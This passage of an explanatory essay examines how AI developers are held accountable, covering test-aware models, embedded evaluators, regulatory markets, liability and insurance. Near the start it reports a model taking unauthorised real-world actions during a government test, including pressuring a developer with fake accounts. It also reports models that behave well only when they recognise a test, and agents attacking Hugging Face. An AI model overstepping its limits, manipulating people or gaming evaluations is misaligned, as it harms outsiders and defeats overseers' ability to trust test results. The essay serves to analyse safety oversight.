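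An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody designed it to. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". Because of it, a good result may mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. If a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but recognises 95 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, inspectors should expect to see it misbehave once in 1,000 tests rather than 20 times. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognises 99 percent of tests, they will probably see no misbehaviour and may conclude that the new model is safer.

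Inspectors had trouble telling safe from unsafe models after a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked the company's Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in similar tests, but that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. A customer could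 not tell which from the two sets of results.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists limitations of its own assessment, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

Rare failures would be hard to find even if models never recognised a test. A fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. Inspectors can improve the odds by searching for situations likely to trigger it, which is one purpose of red-teaming. But they then learn less about how often the fault would occur in ordinary use.

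Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, including whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings. Apollo argues that final tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it now does the kind of inspection it recommends, but a test can't prevent damage that happened before the test began.

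### Inspectors inside AI companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September 2026 are supposed to fill this gap. Within two months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both given outsiders access, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving employee-like access to a team of six from the non-profit METR. The team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the team to the government inspectors who work inside large banks. It also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they inspect.

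OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) outlines a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

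| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do before they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review for Anthropic | The internal version of one risk report | Veto the review or redact any part (it did neither) |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | Redact information in set categories, but not veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope, for four months | Redact confidential information and request a delay |
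| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment tests, for six weeks | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Apollo did obtain the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers could mistake a narrow inspection that found nothing for evidence of overall safety.

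METR has published several unfavourable reviews of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that a February report did not adequately support the company's conclusion about the risk of AI automating research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the danger that models might pursue aims their developers never intended. The review began before METR had employee-like access, and the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"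 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A customer who read only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss most of this. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that conclusion may not hold for the next model, which will be more capable.

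METR's next two reports, both from November, show how much an inspector's findings depend on access. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

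For the other report, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on clearly specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

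METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, which was broader than the set categories it had announced in October. It said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

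That reason is hard to dismiss, since publishing the company's methods might well intensify the race. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning against the evidence, so METR's accuracy becomes a credence quality too. Readers at least know that something is missing, because METR had the right to say so and to describe the important gaps.

METR's independence therefore matters a great deal. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

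By the standards of the Gujarat experiment, METR does well on payment, since it took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. It does badly on selection, because Anthropic invited it and could choose someone else next time. No one routinely repeats its work, either. METR's criticisms suggest that it doesn't automatically approve what it inspects, but only a second inspector with the same access could show whether it has been too lenient.

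An inspector's requests can also lead a company to look harder. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of security tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during such tests. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company might not have found this incident if it hadn't had to prepare for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records and found no further case as serious.

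Funding for this work is unsettled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. If much of Anthropic's money ends up paying its own evaluators, the arrangement will resemble the one in Gujarat before the experiment, when factories paid their own auditors.

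### Have safety scores changed what anyone buys?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, already publicly grades AI companies on their safety practices. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−.

Nobody appears to have shown that a grade like this changed a customer's choice. In Zou's survey, the more trusted assistant had far fewer users, which suggests that any effect on consumers is small compared with that of habit and familiarity. Businesses may take more notice of such grades because they have staff to read safety reports.

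Researchers could run a study like Jin and Leslie's on a service such as OpenRouter. They could publish a safety score for half of the models, chosen at random, and see whether customers moved towards the ones that scored well. They would need to measure accidents separately, given what Ho and colleagues found about restaurants.

AI safety grades are harder to use than the hygiene grades in restaurant windows. A diner sees the grade when choosing where to eat, every restaurant in the area uses the same scale, and the diner is the one who would fall ill. Someone buying an AI product has to look for the grade, which may describe the company's policies more than the product. The embedded evaluators don't yet offer an alternative. Their scope and access differ between companies, so their verdicts on Anthropic and OpenAI aren't comparable.

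### Licensed inspectors who compete

Gillian Hadfield, one of Askell's co-authors, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the targets, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed them.

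New York's garages show a risk in this idea, because they were also private inspectors competing for customers who were legally required to hire an inspector. Hadfield and Clark respond that the government can judge regulators by their results, but this works only if a lenient regulator's failures become visible in time.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay the regulators in such a market. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. A regulator can pay 1 for good detection methods, which catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, or pay nothing and catch nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to take precautions.

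The government can't tell good regulators from bad ones directly, so it must choose between two ways of paying them. A bounty goes only to regulators that catch an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call "vigilant" incentives, every regulator receives a payment but loses it if the government later finds an unsafe company that the regulator missed. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator's net earnings for each company it oversees are as follows:

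| How companies behave | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row shows why bounties fail. A good regulator deters companies from taking risks, so it catches nobody and earns nothing to cover its costs. A larger bounty doesn't help, because there is still nobody to catch. Regulators then stop investing in detection, and companies go back to taking risks. Vigilant incentives pay regulators for the deterrence itself, which leaves the good regulator better off.

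The last row shows a weakness of vigilant incentives. If companies habitually behave safely whoever is watching, a bad regulator earns more than a good one. Regulators then become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return, so in the model there are always some bad regulators.

The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), compares this market with a government that inspects companies directly. A government as good at detection as the private regulators would deter more unsafe behaviour, but it would also slow companies down when the risk was too low to justify it. Private regulators in the model tend to avoid this because they stop investing in detection where it does little good. This advantage matters less when AI could do a lot of harm to outsiders, because needless caution then does less harm than a missed danger. The market also works less well with only about ten AI companies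 than with 50, which is a drawback for regulating the most advanced models, since few companies build them.

The model assumes that companies don't bid for lenient regulators, an assumption that matters especially for AI. Bova expects that if the market set the fees, companies would pay more to auditors who were likely to judge them favourably, as drivers in New York seem to have preferred garages that passed their cars. A government could prevent this by assigning regulators to companies at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat.

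The other assumption is that the government eventually discovers what a poor regulator missed. If it discovers only a fraction v of these failures, a poor regulator keeps a payment of g with probability 1 − v and earns g(1 − v) on average, while a good one earns g − 1. Good detection is more profitable only if v is greater than 1/g. The government must therefore discover more than 83 percent of the failures if the payment is 1.2, but only a little over 20 percent if it is 5. However, paying that much also encourages regulators to hold back companies whose products carry little risk.

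This could work for frequent, visible harm such as fraud or faulty medical advice, where complaints and accident reports would soon expose a poor regulator. It would be much harder with flaws that might stay hidden for years and then cause a catastrophe. The government would have to look for such flaws itself, with inspectors at least as good as the ones it was paying, or require someone such as an insurer to stake money on the regulator's judgement.

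## Do sellers pay for the harm they cause?

An insurer that covers an AI company loses money from a flaw its inspectors missed only if somebody makes the company pay for the resulting harm. In the opening example, a company that owned 300 could ignore most of a possible loss of 3,000. Even a very large company is in this position if it could cause harm far greater than what it owns.

### When the harm exceeds the company's value

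By the reasoning in Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a firm worth $800 billion that could cause $5 trillion of damage acts as if the damage were at most $800 billion. Suppose that the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the firm could lower it with four precautions. With invented costs, the precautions compare as follows:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Cut in the yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm prevented | Value to the firm | Value if victims can trace one disaster in ten |
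|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring | $50m | 4 in 10,000 | $2,000m | $320m | $32m |
| More testing before release | $200m | 2 in 10,000 | $1,000m | $160m | $16m |
| Separate hardware for risky tests | $400m | 1 in 10,000 | $500m | $80m | $8m |
| A second full audit | $400m | 0.5 in 10,000 | $250m | $40m | $4m |

The first three safety measures cost less than the harm they prevent. Together they cost $650 million a year and lower the chance of disaster from 10 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The firm buys only the monitoring, which leaves the chance at 6 in 10,000. If victims could trace only one disaster in ten to the firm, it would not buy even the monitoring.

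*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates two problems that economists had often treated as one, companies that cannot pay and companies that nobody catches. The difference matters because courts can correct for a low chance of being caught by awarding more than the damage, but only if the company can pay. If one culprit in ten is caught, they can award ten times the harm. Our firm could pay $50 billion for a harm of $5 billion, but not $50 trillion for a harm of $5 trillion.

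So far the firm has been strictly liable, meaning that it must pay for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose courts expect the first three precautions. The firm can spend $650 million a year on them and owe nothing after a disaster, or it can buy only the monitoring for $50 million and expect to pay an average of $480 million a year in damages, for a total of $530 million. A firm worth more than $1 trillion would find it cheaper to comply, whereas under strict liability it would buy the third precaution only if it were worth at least $4 trillion. As Shavell shows, a negligence rule can therefore lead a company to take proper care even if it could not pay for all the harm. But the court has to know which precautions to demand, and the standard of care for AI is still unsettled.

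The $800 billion is a generous estimate of what victims could collect, because much of an AI company's value lies in its staff and reputation, and that value might not survive a disaster. If it didn't, the owners would lose their money anyway, and lawsuits would add little to that loss.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a far smaller liability of $20 billion, which it estimates is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from 2025, it concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, that OpenAI and Anthropic might need to raise money from investors, and that smaller developers might go bankrupt. The leading developers are much larger now, so a $20 billion claim is less likely to ruin them, but a $5 trillion disaster would still cost far more than they could pay.

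### Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco

Sellers can also avoid paying when harm takes years to appear, is spread thinly across many people, or has many possible sources.

Leaded petrol had all three features. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and sales began in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The makers suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research, and the industry then paid for most of it. Sales resumed in 1926.

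Drivers had little reason to stop buying leaded petrol, because it made their engines run better and most of the lead went into other people's air. A child with lead in the blood could not show which company's petrol had put it there. The American government began to restrict lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. Ethyl, the best-known producer of the lead additive, sued to stop the restrictions and lost. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters, although manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in food cans. The ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took full effect in 1996, 73 years after the first sale.

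Asbestos injuries were relatively easy to trace, because two of the diseases it causes have few other causes and many victims could name the products they had worked with. But the cancers often appeared decades after exposure. By 1930, a British government study had found lung disease in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American manufacturer, wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". American consumption kept growing until 1973, when a federal appeals court confirmed that manufacturers could be liable for failing to warn workers.

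Lawsuits and limits on workplace exposure then did much to end the asbestos trade in the United States. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had made claims, and defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion, according to the research organisation RAND. Only about 42 percent of that money reached the claimants. A court overturned most of a government ban in 1991, and the government did not ban the last type still imported until 2024. Liability therefore worked in that it bankrupted sellers, but many of the managers who had made the decisions were gone by then.

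Tobacco is a harder case for market optimists because most of the victims were customers. Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American companies ran newspaper advertisements disputing the evidence. In 1963 the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote privately: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." For four decades, the companies defeated or outlasted almost every smoker who sued. In 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and raised cigarette prices to help cover it.

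Smokers did respond to the danger, but slowly. Official warnings, taxes and smoking bans helped reduce the share of American adults who smoked from 42 percent in 1965 to under 12 percent in 2022, but cigarettes are still legal. Companies also competed to make their cigarettes seem safe. Kent's filter, which its maker advertised in the early 1950s as protection for smokers' health, contained asbestos. Later, "light" cigarettes did well in tests on smoking machines, but smokers inhaled more deeply to get the same nicotine.

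These are notorious failures, so they can't show how often liability fails, but they help sort AI harms by how likely the seller is to pay. AI-written fraud resembles leaded petrol, because victims can seldom trace it to one company. Harm to a user's mental health over years could resemble tobacco. A sudden disaster from a known company's model would be easier to trace than any of the three, but the damage might be more than the company could pay.

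### Insurers that inspect

Insurance can make sellers pay now, through premiums, for part of a loss that may come much later. It also gives the insurer a reason to look for dangers before an accident, which is why some people see it as a private way to improve safety.

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers enforcing safety. In April 1865, a boiler explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,100 people on the Mississippi. The next year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold insurance along with regular inspections. Its inspectors could demand repairs, and the company could refuse to insure a boiler that failed inspection.

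Insurance was voluntary at first. Massachusetts passed strict rules on boiler construction in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and engineers published a national code a few years later. Many states now require inspections and allow insurers' inspectors to do them. The Hartford company published lists of explosions, but these counts cannot isolate the effect of its inspections, because careful owners were probably more willing to let inspectors in. Boilers were also a favourable case for insurers because an explosion usually wrecked the owner's own factory, so the owner wanted protection too.

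Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers. Manufacturers pay for the tests, much as bond issuers pay for their credit ratings, an arrangement that went wrong. But the insurers that first funded the laboratory had to pay for fires. Federal law does not require the laboratory's label on most household goods, but manufacturers seek it because shops, insurers and local electrical codes often call for a recognised mark.

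The laboratory's record is hard to measure, since wiring, building rules and fire services improved over the same period. One of its mistakes was accepting the aluminium wiring that builders put into about two million American homes between 1965 and 1973. A survey for the Consumer Product Safety Commission later found that connections in homes with the older aluminium wire were 55 times as likely to reach conditions that could start a fire as those in homes with copper.

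Private insurers would not cover the whole risk of nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American operators to buy $60 million of insurance, provided up to $500 million more from the government and capped liability at the total. Operators now carry $500 million of private cover for each site and must contribute to a shared pool if an accident's damage exceeds that, which brings the total to about $16 billion. In return for the cap, they give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident.

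The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost the equivalent of about $190 billion. If an American accident cost that much, the legal cap on liability would mean that operators owed nothing for the last $174 billion unless Congress changed the law. The cap therefore creates the same problem as the bankruptcy of a company without enough assets, because in both cases the company doesn't pay for all the harm it causes.

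Nuclear insurers still check the risks they do cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on the results. But government inspectors and an inspection body run jointly by the operators check the same plants, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers add to safety.

### When insurance reduces harm

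Insurance can also make customers careless, because somebody else will pay for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In Shavell's model, how careful customers are depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device and can charge less if it has. But if the insurer cannot tell how well the plant trains its operators, the insured company has less reason to train them properly. Similarly, an insurer could check that a company records what its AI agents do, but would find it harder to tell whether staff act on warnings.

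Some of the best evidence comes from a study of underground fuel tanks, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White. Michigan had used a public fund to pay for cleaning up leaks, and the fund did not charge owners of risky tanks more. After the state closed the fund, owners turned to private insurers whose premiums reflected the condition of the tanks, and the frequency of costly leaks fell by more than 20 percent.

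A second study, Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), tested the judgment-proof problem directly. It found that about 6 percent of oil and gas producers in Texas left the market immediately when the state began requiring them to buy bonds that would pay for environmental damage if they went bankrupt. The producers that left were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply, while the largest producers, which could already pay for their damage, did not change their output.

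Insurers in both cases could learn a good deal from a tank's age or an operator's record. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws on a wide range of such cases to work out when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. The conditions it finds most favourable are:

- **A large possible loss to outsiders.** Customers already put pressure on sellers over faulty products, so insurers have more to add where the victims are strangers.
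- **A few large policies.** People in the industry say that policies above about $100 million receive much more attention. With many small policies, it is cheaper to wait for claims and adjust the price.
- **Specialist insurers.** Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have done especially well because the policyholders keep the savings from fewer accidents.
- **Little competition between insurers.** An insurer that pays for safety research helps its rivals' customers too, so it spends more if it has most of the market.
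- **Clear and strict liability.** If a company can escape liability by hiding evidence, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for safety.

Long delays remove most of these advantages. Insurers that sold policies to asbestos companies in the 1950s faced claims decades later. By then, some of the companies no longer existed, and a higher premium could not change what they had done. Trout, who wrote the study, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance. Trout says the research was complete before the job began and that the company did not pay for it.

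### AI cover in 2026

AI developers already pay for some harm. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The victims were authors and publishers who could identify their own books. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing for defence, but OpenAI had not agreed by early September.

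Developers use contracts to shift other losses onto customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers have similar terms. A business that pays $20,000 a year for a model could recover at most $20,000 if the model's mistake cost it $2 million. The developers make an exception for intellectual property claims. These terms don't bind people who never signed them, but someone in that position may find it easier to sue the business that used the model than the developer.

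That business may have no insurance either. Allen reports that more than 60 American insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies in 2026, and that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a claim merely because the claimant alleged that AI was used. AIG got permission for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, thinks many businesses have lost cover without realising it.

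Other policies have no terms about AI. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in this "silent" cover, which nobody had priced. Silent cover does little to discourage carelessness, because the insurer pays for accidents without having asked about precautions.

An insurance exclusion isn't always bad for safety, because a rich company without insurance bears its own losses and so has a strong reason to be careful. But when a small company can't pay for the harm it causes, the exclusion leaves victims without compensation and removes an inspector who might have prevented the accident.

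Some insurers do sell AI cover. Munich Re agrees a target, such as an error rate, with its customer and pays if the model does worse. AIUC insures companies that pass tests against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, and requires outside evaluations every quarter. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs is one of its customers. This links safety to price, as boiler insurance did, and AIUC loses money if its standard is too lenient. To show that the standard reduces harm, AIUC would need to compare its customers' accidents with those of similar companies without the certificate.

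The amounts on offer are small:

| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest limit on a specialist AI policy | $50 million |
| OpenAI's cover for new AI risks, as reported in October 2025 | up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Rough upper limit for one company's commercial insurance | $20 billion |
| The disaster in the example above | $5 trillion |

OpenAI's reported insurance would pay for 0.006 percent of the damage in the last row. Insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks partly because so many businesses depend on the same few models. They can afford to cover many separate accidents because these seldom happen together, but a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

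### Should governments require cover?

Companies that cannot pay for a disaster have little reason to insure against it. If our $800 billion firm could buy $5 trillion of cover, 84 percent of the premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell (2005) examines two remedies, requiring a company to own enough to pay for the harm it might cause and requiring it to buy insurance. No AI company could meet the first requirement for a $5 trillion disaster. Some decentralised networks apply that requirement on a small scale by having participants put up a stake, which they lose if they misbehave.

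Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance modelled on that for nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring it only of the few most advanced developers, for a specified list of catastrophes, with coverage limits of at least $2 billion. Developers could not use captives, which are insurance companies they own, because a captive pays with its parent's money and has little reason to contradict its parent. They could form a mutual insurer, and if they failed to, the government could make existing insurers provide the cover jointly.

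Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, but that the total available would probably fall well short of $2 billion. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Cyber insurance usually costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of its limit.

The premium's effect on safety depends on how the insurer sets it. In the example, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, so the expected claim on a $2 billion policy is $2 million a year. Better monitoring would lower that by $800,000, far less than its $50 million cost. But if the insurer charged $200 million because it was unsure of the risk, and halved the price for companies that took the first two precautions, the $100 million saving would pay for the monitoring but not for the testing as well. For the largest disasters, an insurer would have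 to influence safety mainly by inspecting companies and refusing to cover careless ones.

One objection is that insurers lack the data to do this. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which businesses that use AI rather than build it barely appear. Past losses also vary widely. Air Canada had to pay the passenger it misled several hundred dollars, while a deepfake of company executives cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. None of this helps much in estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Supporters reply that governments have the same problem, and that an insurer with $2 billion at risk would at least pay people to study it.

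Premiums may also not reflect each company's risk. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* presents cyber insurance as a model because insurers ask about a customer's security and charge less when it is good. According to Allen, however, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, and had arguably helped to finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

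The insurers' profits don't settle this disagreement. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks hit companies around the world, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 percent of their premiums. They had evidently charged enough in total, but an insurer can do that without knowing which customers are careless. Trout replies that even crude premiums, based on how widely a company deploys its models, would discourage companies from deploying them too fast. Such premiums would do less to reward a company for deploying the same models more carefully.

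Others doubt that compulsion is necessary. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies pay some claims and a separate market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, though, and it still excludes many catastrophes.

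Allen would rather start with better information and independent inspection than with a mandate. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed inspectors for AI, helped fund his report. Some laws based on that idea would reduce what sellers pay. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a company was not liable for a harm if a licensed inspector had verified its system against that type of risk. Victims could overturn the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as misleading the inspector, so they would bear the loss if the inspector had merely been lenient.

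No private policy could cover the $4.2 trillion that our firm would leave unpaid. The AIUC report suggests copying the layers of nuclear insurance, with about $500 million of private cover for each developer, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, then the government. If the government covered the rest for free, the firm would be no more careful than before. Trout has proposed elsewhere that the government should charge a premium based on the risk. In the example, a fair premium for the missing $4.2 trillion would be $4.2 billion a year. Better monitoring would reduce that by nearly $1.7 billion, so the firm would be willing to spend $50 million on monitoring.

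The government would not need $4.2 trillion for this to work, since the premium would act as a tax on danger. But it would need to estimate the danger, and an official who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would charge $42 million. The firm would then save less than $17 million by improving its monitoring. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form. These reports would help insurers price common accidents within a few years, but would be much less help in pricing a disaster expected once in a thousand years.

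## Does rivalry lower safety, and can rivals police themselves?

Aviation already has the kind of standard accident reports that Schwarcz and Wolff want for AI. Investigators look for the cause of every serious crash and publish what they find, so researchers can check whether competition has made airlines more or less careful. Market discipline should work better in aviation than in AI, because most victims of a crash are paying customers and everybody knows which airline was flying.

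### What a crash costs an airline

Insurers pay most of the direct costs of an airline crash, such as the aircraft and compensation for families, but they do not cover the loss of passengers who then book with other airlines. Some people have therefore argued that the fear of losing passengers keeps airlines careful. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) tested this in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*. They found little or no fall in bookings after crashes before 1978, when the government still controlled fares, and only weak signs of a fall after later crashes.

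Airlines' share prices fell after crashes, but not by much. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage put the average shareholder loss that Borenstein and Zimmerman found at $4.5 million, and the temporary loss of bookings at about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. If a crash kills 100 people and each death counts as a $3 million loss, the harm is $300 million, and the $4.5 million shareholder loss equals 1.5 percent of it. The airline may also pay higher insurance premiums, but Moses and Savage say these depended more on the whole industry's record than on any one airline's.

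Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated crashes by cause in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) and found stronger market discipline. An airline's share price fell significantly when the airline was to blame and barely moved when it wasn't. They traced part of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damaged reputation. Aircraft manufacturers have more to lose, and Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that they lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that cast doubt on the soundness of the aircraft. Lawsuits and regulation could not explain all of that loss, according to Chalk.

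Savage points out that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although in theory some should offer more safety at a higher fare. One reason may be that passengers have little information about how safe each airline is. If there is one fatal accident for every 2 million flights, an airline with 100,000 flights a year can expect one every 20 years. An airline of the same size but twice as dangerous can expect one every 10 years, so passengers might fly with it for most of a decade before learning anything from its record.

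### Thin profits and accidents

Competition could also affect safety by leaving airlines less money to spend on it. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She used each airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, to predict its accidents the following year. Because the accidents came after the margin was measured, their cost could not have lowered it.

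Airlines with higher margins had fewer accidents. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference between airlines, went with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate. The association was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that some managers are good at both making money and preventing accidents.

The link was clearest among small airlines. By Rose's estimates, a small airline whose margin fell by 5 percentage points would have 11 to 15 percent more accidents the next year. She found no clear effect for the largest airlines, but her accident data were too sparse to rule out that the link was the same for airlines of every size. Reports of less serious incidents in the 1980s showed the difference between small and large airlines much more strongly, though they are less reliable because airlines decide what to report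 as an incident.

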